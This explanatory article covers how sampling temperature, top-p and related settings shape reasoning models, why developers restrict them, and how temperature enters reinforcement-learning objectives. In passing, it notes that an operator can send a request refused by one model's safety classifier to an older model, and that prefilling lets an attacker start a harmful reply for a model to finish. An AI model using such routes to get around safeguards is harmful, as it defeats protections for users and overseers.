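# Reasoning models trained and served at fixed sampling settings

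## Sampling settings and reasoning models

A large language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one. The sampler's best-known setting is temperature, a number that makes the pick more predictable when it is low and more random when it is high. For years, whoever ran a model chose the temperature freely. Since 2024, however, developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have increasingly recommended particular sampler settings, ignored attempts to change them, or rejected such attempts with an error.

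One of these errors appears in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The request went to gpt-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, with the temperature set to 0.2. The server returned error 400, the standard web code for a bad request, with the message "Only the default (1) value is supported." The programmer who posted the error, and whose fix was to delete the setting, told others not to worry about temperature because GPT-5 is a reasoning model. One contributor questioned that reason, asking whether reasoning models pick their tokens without any randomness and, if not, why controlling the randomness would stop being useful.

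In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a programmer looking for a replacement for an older model got the same error with temperature set to 0.1. Someone replied that low settings had been good for classifications, judgements and code, where one wants the top choice and not a random alternative. Models newer than GPT-5 are also restricted. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is switched on, and Anthropic rejects any non-default value for its Claude Opus 5.

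A temperature of 0.2 may be a reasonable setting that the developer has removed, or one that nobody built the model to use. Which is true depends on how temperature affects generated text and what role it played in training.

### From scores to text

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the network assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size and can be negative, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called the softmax converts them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the usual form with temperature included. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

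$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. Temperature shrinks or stretches the gaps between logits before either step.

Suppose a model in the middle of a maths problem has only three candidates for its next token, "so", "but" and "wait", with logits 2, 1 and 0. (A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but three are enough to show the effect.)

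| Temperature | "so" | "but" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At temperature 1, the softmax leaves the logits unchanged, and the model samples "wait" about 9% of the time. At 0.5, that falls to less than 2%, and at 0.2, the setting in the rejected request, to about once in 22,000 samples. Temperature never changes the ranking of the three tokens, but lowering it sharply increases the odds of a more likely token over a less likely one. "So" is 2.7 times as likely as "but" at temperature 1 and 148 times as likely at 0.2.

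Temperature leaves every token with some chance of being chosen, while top-k and top-p remove some tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. They wanted to remove what they called the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together get too much of the probability. A small fixed k excludes good tokens when hundreds of continuations are reasonable, and a large one admits bad tokens when only one or two are. With top-p, the number of tokens kept varies with the distribution, typically between one and a thousand.

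These settings interact. Suppose the sampler applies temperature first, then top-p at 0.8, to the same three tokens. At temperature 1, "so" has a probability of 0.67, which is below the threshold, and the sampler also keeps "but". After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 0.5, "so" has a probability of 0.87 and is the only token kept, which leaves no randomness at this step.

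Repetition penalties also change token probabilities. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* defines a presence penalty as one that applies to tokens already in the generated text. A frequency penalty grows with the number of times a token has appeared. The common method is to subtract the penalty from the token's logit. If "so" has already appeared and the presence penalty is 1, its logit falls from 2 to 1, equal to the logit of "but".

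The sampler then draws one token at random according to the final probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, "so" in the example, instead of drawing one at random. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero. The formula cannot divide by zero, so interfaces treat a temperature of 0 as an instruction to decode greedily. Google Cloud warns that a small amount of variation is still possible at this setting, and rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks highest.

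Holtzman and colleagues found that both greedy decoding and sampling from the full distribution worked poorly for long open-ended passages from GPT-2, a model from 2019. Methods that favored high-probability text, such as greedy decoding, fell into loops, and each repetition of a phrase made the next repetition more probable. With sampling from the full distribution, an unlikely token could become part of the context and make the following tokens worse. Current systems are far more capable than GPT-2 and may not fail in the same ways, but the mechanism still applies because every model that writes token by token has to continue from whatever its sampler picked.

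The risk of sampling a bad token grows with the length of the output. If the sampler has a one in a thousand chance of picking a bad token at each step, a 200-token reply will usually contain none, while 20,000 tokens of reasoning will contain about twenty. OpenAI says its reasoning models generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. How much harm the bad tokens do depends on whether the model can detect and correct the resulting errors, which depends partly on its training.

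### Training on sampled text

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce this long working. The main method is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises it as a short cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the weights to make the correct answers more likely, and repeat with the same questions. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training changes. Each complete sampled text, including both the working and the answer, is called a rollout.

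Checkable answers can be graded without anyone's opinion. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. The reward can be as simple as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of one such run. To train a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company started from an existing language model and sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every training step. Rules scored each rollout for a correct answer and for putting the working inside the right tags. The training algorithm then subtracted the average reward for that question's 16 rollouts from each rollout's reward and divided the result by their standard deviation. If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the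 tokens in the right rollouts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable.

Over the run, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model rechecked its steps. The reward rules did not include length or rechecking. Some sampled rollouts were longer or included rechecking, those rollouts tended to score well, and the algorithm made similar rollouts more likely.

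Training needs a sampler because the network outputs only logits, and the developer has to decide how to turn them into tokens before generating any rollouts. Greedy decoding would not work, because all 16 rollouts would be the same or nearly the same and would earn the same reward, making every score relative to the average zero. Lambert makes the general point that questions a model always or never solves give it nothing to learn from, because there is no difference between the answers. The developer therefore wants variety, and temperature is the obvious way to get it. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes temperature as directly affecting the variety of rollouts and so how widely training explores. With too much variety, however, the rollouts stop making sense.

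DeepSeek used a temperature of 1 to train R1-Zero. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, it used 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 0.7 in the second, after finding that higher values in the second stage produced incoherent text. A model may therefore have more than one training temperature. Training also involves other sampling settings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, sampled rollouts at temperature 1.0 with top-p at 0.95, so the least probable tokens at each step could not appear in the training text.

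In reinforcement learning the policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. For a language model the action is the next token, and the probability that counts is the one after the sampler settings have done their work. Two temperatures applied to the same weights give two policies. Only a policy can produce rollouts and earn rewards, although the update afterwards changes only the weights. (Which temperature the update itself should assume is a separate mathematical question.)

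### Whose setting, and which "model"

Sampling settings matter to three parties. The developer trains the model and publishes or serves it. The operator builds an application on the model, either by sending requests to the developer's API or by running published weights on its own machines. The end user reads the output and, in most applications, never sees a temperature setting. One firm can fill more than one role, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

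An operator's control over sampling settings depends heavily on how they access the model. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1, so anyone who runs them controls the entire sampler. DeepSeek can recommend a temperature for those copies but cannot enforce it. Requests to gpt-5-mini pass through OpenAI's interface, where OpenAI can enforce a setting.

People use "the model" to mean at least three things. The first is the weights, which turn a text into logits and have no temperature. The second is the weights together with a sampler, which generates text. R1-Zero's score of 77.9% belongs to this combination, since the weights alone produce no answers to grade. The third is the served product, which includes much more than the weights and sampler.

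Operators of OpenAI's reasoning models can set the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does and is separate from the sampler. Some of the models also have a "pro" mode that does extra work before answering. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and offers a summary, and it runs monitoring for misaligned behaviour alongside GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's product, the weights can change too, because an operator can arrange for the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer a cybersecurity request that a safety classifier on Claude Opus 5 refuses.

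Much of the confusion in the forum threads comes from mixing up these meanings. According to the error text, "this model" does not support a temperature of 0.2. That is true of the served product, but it cannot be true of the weights, because any set of logits can be divided by 0.2. It is debatable whether it is also true in some sense of the weights with their sampler, so that gpt-5-mini at 0.2 would be a worse or a different system from the one OpenAI trained.

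One of two possible interpretations is that the trained policy includes the sampler as well as the weights. On this view, training rewarded text sampled at particular settings, so the weights adapted to those settings much as they adapted to the training questions. An operator who serves the model at another temperature is running a policy that was never scored in training. If this interpretation is right, quality should fall as the serving temperature moves away from the training temperature, models trained at different temperatures should do best at different settings, and developers' recommendations should follow their training recipes.

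The second reading treats sampling settings as the operator's choice. The model supplies probabilities, and how best to sample from them depends on the task, which the operator knows and the developer does not. Older guidance is based on this assumption. Holtzman and colleagues presented top-p as a method for use with any model, and DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* recommends 0.0 for coding and mathematics, 1.0 for data analysis and 1.3 for translation. On this view, a well-trained reasoning model should work across a fair range of temperatures, and the best value should depend more on the task than on the training recipe. A developer who disallows a temperature of 0.2 would then need some reason other than the settings used to sample rollouts during training.

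## What developers recommend, ignore or reject

Most developers who restrict sampling settings have not said why, but they have published the restrictions, with values and dates, in enough detail to rule out some explanations.

Some developers only recommend sampling settings, and operators can disregard the advice. Some interfaces silently ignore the values that operators set, while others reject them with an error, either only while the model is reasoning or on every request. For hosted models, the main documents are OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* and its later GPT-6 guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, a Gemini guide from Google, and *模型参数参考* ("Model parameter reference") from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

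In order of strictness, the main rules since 2024 are:

| Response to another value | Developer | Model | Since | Recommended or permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 weights | January 2025 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 |
| Allowed | Alibaba | Qwen3 weights, when reasoning | April 2025 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| Allowed | OpenAI | gpt-oss weights | August 2025 | Temperature 1, top-p 1 |
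| Allowed | Google | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Temperature 1 |
| Ignored | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Google's own settings |
| Rejected while reasoning | Anthropic | Claude models before Opus 4.7 | 2025 | Default temperature and top-k, top-p from 0.95 to 1 |
| Rejected while reasoning | OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | December 2025 | Defaults |
| Rejected while reasoning | OpenAI | GPT-6 family | 2026 | Defaults |
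| Always rejected | OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | Temperature 1, top-p 1 |
| Always rejected | OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | Temperature 1 |
| Always rejected | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | April 2026 | Default temperature and top-k, top-p 0.99 |
| Always rejected | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | By May 2026 | Temperature 1.0 when reasoning and 0.6 when not, top-p 0.95 |
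| Always rejected | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | By September 2026 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 |
| Rejected even at the default | Anthropic | All Claude models, under the newest API version | October 2026 | None |

### Recommended values

Developers can only recommend sampling settings for models with open weights. In the model card for DeepSeek-R1, the description that accompanies the weights, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, with top-p at 0.95. DeepSeek says this is to avoid endless repetition and incoherent text. Low temperatures tend to cause the first problem and high temperatures the second.

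DeepSeek's recommended temperatures for R1 are close to those it used to sample rollouts in training, but don't match them exactly. It trained R1 at a temperature of 1 and then at 0.7, which is the top of the recommended range. The preferred value, 0.6, is lower than either. DeepSeek may have tried several temperatures on the finished model and kept the one that worked best, rather than basing its recommendation on the training recipe.

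Alibaba recommends different settings for its Qwen3 models depending on whether reasoning is turned on. With reasoning, it recommends a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20. Without it, Alibaba raises the temperature to 0.7 and lowers top-p to 0.8. It also warns against greedy decoding when the model is reasoning, because this can reduce quality and cause endless repetition, a problem DeepSeek also reported. For gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning models, OpenAI recommends a temperature of 1 and top-p of 1, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

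Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 can stop a token from ever being sampled. In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, "wait" has a probability of 9% at OpenAI's settings. At a temperature of 0.6 it falls to about 3%, and "so" and "but" together reach 97%. Because that exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, the sampler removes "wait", and a model that would have rechecked its work about once in eleven times at this step never does. Real distributions vary from step to step, and R1 evidently still rechecks its work at 0.6, but the example shows why one developer's recommended settings may not suit another developer's model.

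Many operators use these recommendations without reading them. Developers often publish a configuration file with the weights, usually called generation_config.json, which can contain a temperature, a top-p and a top-k. vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, loads this file by default and applies its values to any request that does not set its own. An operator can override the values in a request or tell vLLM at launch to ignore the file. Operators who run identical weights in different software can therefore end up with different sampling settings without choosing them.

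Google hosts Gemini 3, so it could have enforced a temperature. Instead, in its developer guide of November 2025, it said it would "strongly recommend" keeping the default of 1.0. Google explained that Gemini 3's reasoning was optimised for that setting, and that lower temperatures could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on difficult mathematics and reasoning. This supports the view that the sampler is part of the trained system more directly than anything in the open-weight model cards does. However, "optimised" could mean either that Google trained Gemini 3 on rollouts sampled at 1.0 or that it chose 1.0 after testing the finished model.

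### Values that have no effect

About eight months later, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Requests that include these parameters still succeed, but the values have no effect. Google said the deprecation would apply to all future Gemini releases, and that later generations would return an error for such requests.

Google announced the change without giving a reason or repeating its warning about looping. For programmers who want more predictable output, it suggests only writing explicit rules in the system instruction, the standing text that precedes a user's request.

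When an API ignores a setting instead of rejecting it, old programs keep running, but the change is easier to miss. Google's example of code to delete sets the temperature to 0.7, top-p to 0.9 and top-k to 40. A programmer who leaves those lines in gets no sign that the sampler is using other values. Someone reading the code later would reasonably assume that the model had run at a temperature of 0.7.

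An intermediary can also ignore a value that the developer's own interface would reject. OpenRouter offers models from many developers through a single interface. If a request to Claude Opus 4.7 includes a temperature, OpenRouter discards the value and the request succeeds, whereas Anthropic's own interface returns an error. A successful request is therefore poor evidence that a model ran at the requested temperature.

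### Values that cause an error

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it fixed temperature and top-p at 1 and both repetition penalties at 0. It described these restrictions as beta limitations, along with missing features such as streaming and tool use. Later models added the missing features, but temperature remained fixed. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error if a developer tries to change it.

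OpenAI relaxed the rule for later models in the series. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have a reasoning effort called "none" for faster replies, and OpenAI says both accept temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities at that setting. At any other effort, a request that includes one of them fails. Since "none" is the default for both models, a program can run with a temperature of 0.2 until its programmer raises the effort to "low".

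(A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a token. In the example, "so" has a probability of 0.67 at temperature 1 and a log-probability of about −0.41. Operators use these numbers to estimate how confident a model is.)

The GPT-6 family follows the same rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so operators cannot turn reasoning off and therefore cannot change the temperature. OpenAI does offer the setting on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI withheld temperature control on GPT-5, restored it on later models that can run without reasoning, and removed it again from models that always reason.

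With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI fixed the temperatures that had been defaults in its earlier models. In May 2026, its *Model Parameter Reference* gave a default temperature of 0.6 for the Kimi K2 series and 1.0 for the separate K2-thinking series, and marked neither as fixed. Operators of both series could also change the repetition penalties and request up to five answers at once. Kimi K2.6 combines the two kinds of model by letting operators switch reasoning on or off, and its temperature is fixed at 1.0 with reasoning and 0.6 without. Any other temperature returns an error, as does any change to K2.6's top-p or to its repetition penalties, which stay at 0.

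Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi K3 always reason, at a fixed temperature of 1.0. Moonshot fixes top-p at 0.95 for all three newer models, down from a default of 1.0 for the K2 and K2-thinking series. During reasoning, these settings do not change the relative odds of the likely tokens, but they remove the least likely tokens, which hold up to 5% of the probability at each step. Over 20,000 tokens of reasoning, that could prevent up to 1,000 improbable picks.

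Anthropic tightened its rules in stages. In 2025 it offered extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons before answering, and restricted the sampler only in that mode. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, resells Claude, and its *Extended thinking* describes the mode as incompatible with changes to temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic now states the rule for these older models more exactly: while they are thinking, operators cannot change temperature or top-k, but they can set top-p anywhere from 0.95 to 1. This lets operators exclude some of the least likely tokens, but not restrict the model to a few of the most likely ones. In the three-token example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 keeps "wait", while a top-p of 0.8 removes it.

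A smaller restriction applied even without reasoning. From August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted a temperature or a top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Anthropic extended this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that autumn. It did not explain the change, but the two settings interact in ways that are easy to overlook. In the earlier example, halving the temperature made a top-p of 0.8 remove all the randomness.

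Anthropic went much further with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. On that model and every later one, it rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, whether or not the model is thinking. The later models include Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Top-p on these models defaults to 0.99, which removes up to 1% of the probability at each step. A request for a top-p of 1, which would restore that probability, returns an error.

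Anthropic then began to remove the settings from its interface. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* report that version 1.0 of its Python library, which most Python programs would use to send requests to Claude, dropped all three in August 2026. Since October, a new version of the API has rejected them on every model and at every value, including the default. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 still accept a temperature through earlier API versions when thinking is off.

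### Stated and inferred reasons

Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba cite quality as their reason, warning of repetition or worse answers at unsuitable settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot don't explain their restrictions in the documents above, so readers can only infer their motives from the pattern of the rules.

OpenAI's temperature rules fit well with a concern about reasoning. GPT-5.4 lets operators set the temperature only when reasoning is off. OpenAI had little reason to bring the setting back after removing it from GPT-5 if it only wanted fewer settings to support. A bad setting can also do more harm to reasoning than to a short direct answer, because reasoning is longer.

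Concern about reasoning only partly explains Moonshot's rules. K2.6 uses one fixed temperature with reasoning on and another with it off, so operators can't choose the temperature in either mode. If Moonshot were worried only about reasoning, it could let operators choose any temperature for direct answers, as it apparently did with the older K2 series.

Anthropic's rules are the hardest to explain by a need to protect reasoning. Thinking is off on Opus 4.7 unless the operator turns it on, yet Anthropic rejects a temperature of 0.2 even when it is off. With thinking off, Opus 4.6 accepts that temperature under the older API versions. Neither model is reasoning in this state, so protecting reasoning cannot fully explain the difference. Google's change is also hard to explain this way, though less so, because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite does only "minimal" thinking by default and Google still ignores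 the temperature.

Training could still matter. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve direct answers, which also requires sampling at some temperature. Moonshot may have trained K2.6's direct answers at 0.6, and Anthropic may have trained both modes of Opus 4.7 at the default. The rules for Opus 4.7 are therefore evidence against the narrow claim that only reasoning needs a fixed temperature, but they leave open whether the weights have adapted to a particular sampler.

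OpenAI restricts access to log-probabilities under the same rule as temperature. Reading these values does not change which token the sampler picks, so a mismatch between training and serving cannot explain why operators are not allowed to see them.

Log-probabilities may have become less useful. After reasoning through a problem, a model has usually settled on an answer and gives that answer's tokens probabilities close to 1. Another run might reach a different answer with equal confidence. These probabilities would mislead an operator who took them as a measure of reliability, so OpenAI may have preferred not to provide them.

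OpenAI may also be withholding log-probabilities to make its models harder to copy. In distillation, someone trains a new model on the output of an existing one. Log-probabilities make this easier because they show the probability the model assigned to the sampled token and, for some requests, to the alternatives, while ordinary text shows only the sampled token. But OpenAI still provides them at effort "none" on the models that have it, so it cannot be trying to hide them everywhere. It may care most about answers that follow reasoning, which are probably the most valuable to copy.

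Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking* that it limits changes to the text around Claude's recorded reasoning "to protect against distillation". On the newest models, an operator who edits an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed it may get an error. This is good evidence that Anthropic will limit its customers' flexibility to make copying harder, but weak evidence that it would fix the temperature for the same reason. Fixing the temperature at 1 would barely slow copiers down, because they can already collect varied answers by sending the same question many times at the default setting.

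Developers have also stopped accepting prefilled answers, in which a programmer writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. Programmers used them to skip introductory remarks or force a format. Anthropic has rejected prefilled answers since the Claude 4.6 models, one version before it rejected changes to temperature on Opus 4.7. Google stopped accepting them when it began to ignore temperature.

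Several motives could explain this. Prefilling makes the model continue from words its own policy did not produce, so a developer who wanted models to run as they did in training might object to it for the same reason they would object to a changed temperature. It is also a safety risk, because an attacker can write the start of a harmful reply and let the model finish it. Both companies also now offer structured outputs, which make a reply follow a specified format, so they may have seen prefilling as an old workaround they no longer needed to support.

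Anthropic removed more controls in Claude Opus 5.5. According to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, operators can no longer turn thinking off or force the model to use a tool, meaning an outside function such as a web search. Where Anthropic does allow forced tool use, the model calls the tool without thinking first, so the two changes each remove a way to skip the model's reasoning. Operators still have the effort setting, which at Anthropic covers the whole response as well as the thinking. Anthropic seems to be moving towards products in which the operator chooses how hard the model works and the developer decides nearly everything else about how it works. A fixed temperature would fit that design even if other temperatures worked well.

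The October version of Anthropic's API is the clearest case of simplification. It rejects requests that specify the default temperature, even though they would produce exactly the same sampling as requests that leave the temperature out. Concerns about quality, copying or safety therefore cannot explain the rejection. Anthropic is removing an old setting from its interface. However, simplification does not explain why Anthropic had already decided that no operator of Opus 4.7 should use any other temperature.

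Anthropic now marks Claude's text with a statistical pattern that a detector can find but readers cannot see. According to an Anthropic explanation quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All*, a secret key and the preceding few words determine which word the model picks, replacing an ordinary random number generator. Someone with the key can later check whether a text is consistent with those choices. The watermark is therefore part of the sampler, and it depends on the model having more than one plausible word to choose from.

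A low temperature removes most of that choice. In the three-token example, the sampler picks something other than "so" about a third of the time at temperature 1, and the key can influence when. At 0.2, it picks something else less than 1% of the time, so nearly every key would lead to the same word, leaving little for a detector to find. Greedy decoding would leave no random choice for the key to influence.

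Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark when an operator changes temperature, top-p or top-k. The warning does not apply to Opus 4.7 or later models, where operators cannot change these settings. Fixing them clearly helps watermarking, but Anthropic has not said that this is why it did so. The timing also fits this explanation awkwardly. Opus 4.7 rejected changes to temperature from its release in April 2026, but Anthropic did not list its text as watermarked until November, so Anthropic would have been preparing for watermarking about six months ahead.

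## How temperature enters the training objective

Google said it had optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for a temperature of 1.0. The meaning of such a claim depends partly on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which is the same for every developer. Reinforcement learning rewards the text the sampler produces, so the sampler's settings, including temperature, are part of the training objective.

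### The objective and its gradient

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ at some point in the text, and let $\pi_T(v)$ be the probability that the softmax gives $v$ at temperature $T$. The probability of a whole rollout $y$, given a question $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward of all possible rollouts, each weighted by its probability:

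$$J_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Nobody can add up every possible rollout, so training algorithms estimate the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the reward fastest, from a sample. They rely on a standard identity:

$$\nabla_\theta J_T = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_T(y \mid x)\right]$$

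The equation holds because the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The right-hand side is therefore an average over rollouts from $\pi_T$, which sampling can estimate. Most algorithms replace $R$ with the advantage, the reward minus the group's average, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each token contributes its own term. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, give the derivative of one such term without temperature. Dividing the logits by $T$ adds a factor of $1/T$:

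$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_T(v)}{\partial z_u} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mathbb{1}[u=v] - \pi_T(u)\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[u=v]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. If the sampler picks "wait" in the three-token example and the rollout is correct, the derivatives at temperature 1 are −0.67 for "so", −0.24 for "but" and +0.91 for "wait". At temperature 0.5 they are −1.73, −0.23 and +1.97. The derivative for "wait" is about twice as large at 0.5, mostly because of the factor $1/T$, but the sampler picks "wait" almost six times less often.

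### Rollouts at one temperature, loss at another

In a training step, one program generates rollouts at temperature $T$, and another then computes the log-probabilities of the same tokens and differentiates them. The second program can run without dividing the logits by $T$. If it does, the loss is computed for the policy at temperature 1 rather than the policy at temperature $T$ that generated the rollouts.

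The damage is easiest to see when every rollout earns a reward of 1. No token is then better than any other, so the average update should be zero. With matching temperatures it is, because the average of $\mathbb{1}[u=v]$ over sampled tokens is exactly $\pi_T(u)$. With rollouts at $T$ and a loss at 1, the average is $\pi_T(u) - \pi_1(u)$ instead. In the example, that pushes the logits as follows:

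| Rollout temperature | "so" | "but" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.06 |

Training on rollouts sampled at low temperature sharpens the model's probabilities, and training on high-temperature rollouts flattens them, regardless of the quality of the answers. Aghajohari and colleagues call this effect drift. It compounds because each new batch of rollouts comes from weights that have already drifted. If each round fitted the weights perfectly to text the model sampled at temperature 1.5, it would divide the logits by 1.5, and after five rounds the model at temperature 1 would be as random as the original at temperature 7.6.

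Subtracting the average reward removes the drift when all rewards are equal. But partway through a promising rollout, the continuations tend to earn more than the average reward, so the drift returns at those steps.

Zhao and colleagues used a method with no such subtraction, so their training runs are a good place to look for drift. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled rollouts, kept those that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and trained the model to make those more probable. This worked well with rollouts at temperature 1.0. The smaller model's average output fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

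On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the smaller model trained stably only when rollouts were sampled at temperature 1.0. At 1.2 and 1.5, its loss rose throughout training. At 0.3 and 0.6, its answers became too short, and accuracy declined or collapsed.

To explain this, Zhao and colleagues write each token's probability with the logits divided by $T$ and multiply these probabilities to get the probability of a rollout. At $T = 1$ this gives the policy in their loss, but any other temperature gives a different policy, except at steps where all the logits are equal and temperature has no effect. Training at $T = 1.2$ is therefore off-policy, meaning that it updates one policy using text from another.

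The derivation shows that a mismatch exists, and the drift suggests why it would cause this particular harm. The method's loss is roughly the negative average log-probability of the kept tokens. A rising loss therefore means that the model gives less and less probability to text it has just produced, as one would expect if each round flattens the distribution further. Repeated sharpening is consistent with the failures at temperatures 0.3 and 0.6, but it is less clear why it would shorten the answers so much.

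These curves are better evidence about the mismatch between sampling and loss temperatures than about temperature itself. Zhao and colleagues always computed the loss at temperature 1, so rollouts at any other temperature were mismatched. Their advice to sample at 1.0 is sound for that loss, but a run at 1.2 might have converged if the loss had also divided the logits by 1.2. Even their run at 1.0 was slightly off-policy, since the rollouts used top-p at 0.95 and the derivation leaves top-p out. They also scored the finished models at a temperature of 0.6, following DeepSeek's advice for R1, so the policy they evaluated for their headline results was not quite the one they trained.

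Matching the temperature in the training objective to the sampling temperature takes one line of code. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, part of a library for training language models, divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* varies the temperature from token to token, storing each token's temperature with the rollout and dividing the logits by it again during the update.

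A developer can instead leave the temperatures different and correct for the difference with importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that sampled it. With rollouts at temperature 0.5 and a target of 1, "wait" gets a weight of 5.7 and "so" a weight of 0.77. The average is correct, but it depends heavily on rare tokens with large weights.

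In *Let it Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure how noisy this becomes by averaging the square of that ratio. The average is lowest at a sampling temperature of 1 and rises on either side. It is 1.53 for the three-token example at 0.5, and it compounds to about 5,000 over 20 similar tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore cap the ratio, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias. The minimum is at 1 only because they chose the policy at temperature 1 as the target. With a target policy at 0.6, the minimum would be at 0.6.

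### Moving the temperature into the weights

The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, $z = Wh$. Dividing every number in $W$ by $T$ therefore divides every logit by $T$:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Wh}{T}\right) = \text{softmax}\left(\left(\frac{W}{T}\right)h\right)$$

A network with the divided matrix behaves at setting 1 exactly as the old network did at $T$. In the example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 0.5 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 1. (Some models use the same matrix to read tokens in as well as to score them. There one has to do the division just after the last layer's input, by shrinking $h$ instead.)

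A temperature setting therefore has meaning only for a particular set of weights. DeepSeek recommends 0.6 for R1. If it had divided the last layer by 0.6 before publishing and recommended 1.0, the outputs would have been indistinguishable. Running the altered weights at 0.6 would give the same results as running R1 at 0.36. So OpenAI's recommendation of 1 for gpt-oss and DeepSeek's 0.6 for R1 do not show that gpt-oss runs more randomly. Keeping a setting of 0.2 when switching to a new model also does not guarantee the same amount of randomness.

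Pretraining gives temperature 1 a natural meaning. Developers train the model to predict human text with a loss computed at temperature 1, so its probabilities at that setting roughly match how often each token comes next in real text. Reinforcement learning then changes the logits for a different purpose, which weakens this match.

Absorbing the training temperature into the logits doesn't change the ratio of the serving temperature to the training temperature. If that ratio is 1, the operator runs the policy that earned the rewards. If a developer trains at 0.6 and an operator serves at 1, the operator runs that policy at 1.67 times its training temperature. A temperature of 1 therefore has no special status, but the case for matching the two temperatures still holds. This distinction matters for whether the sampler counts as part of the system.

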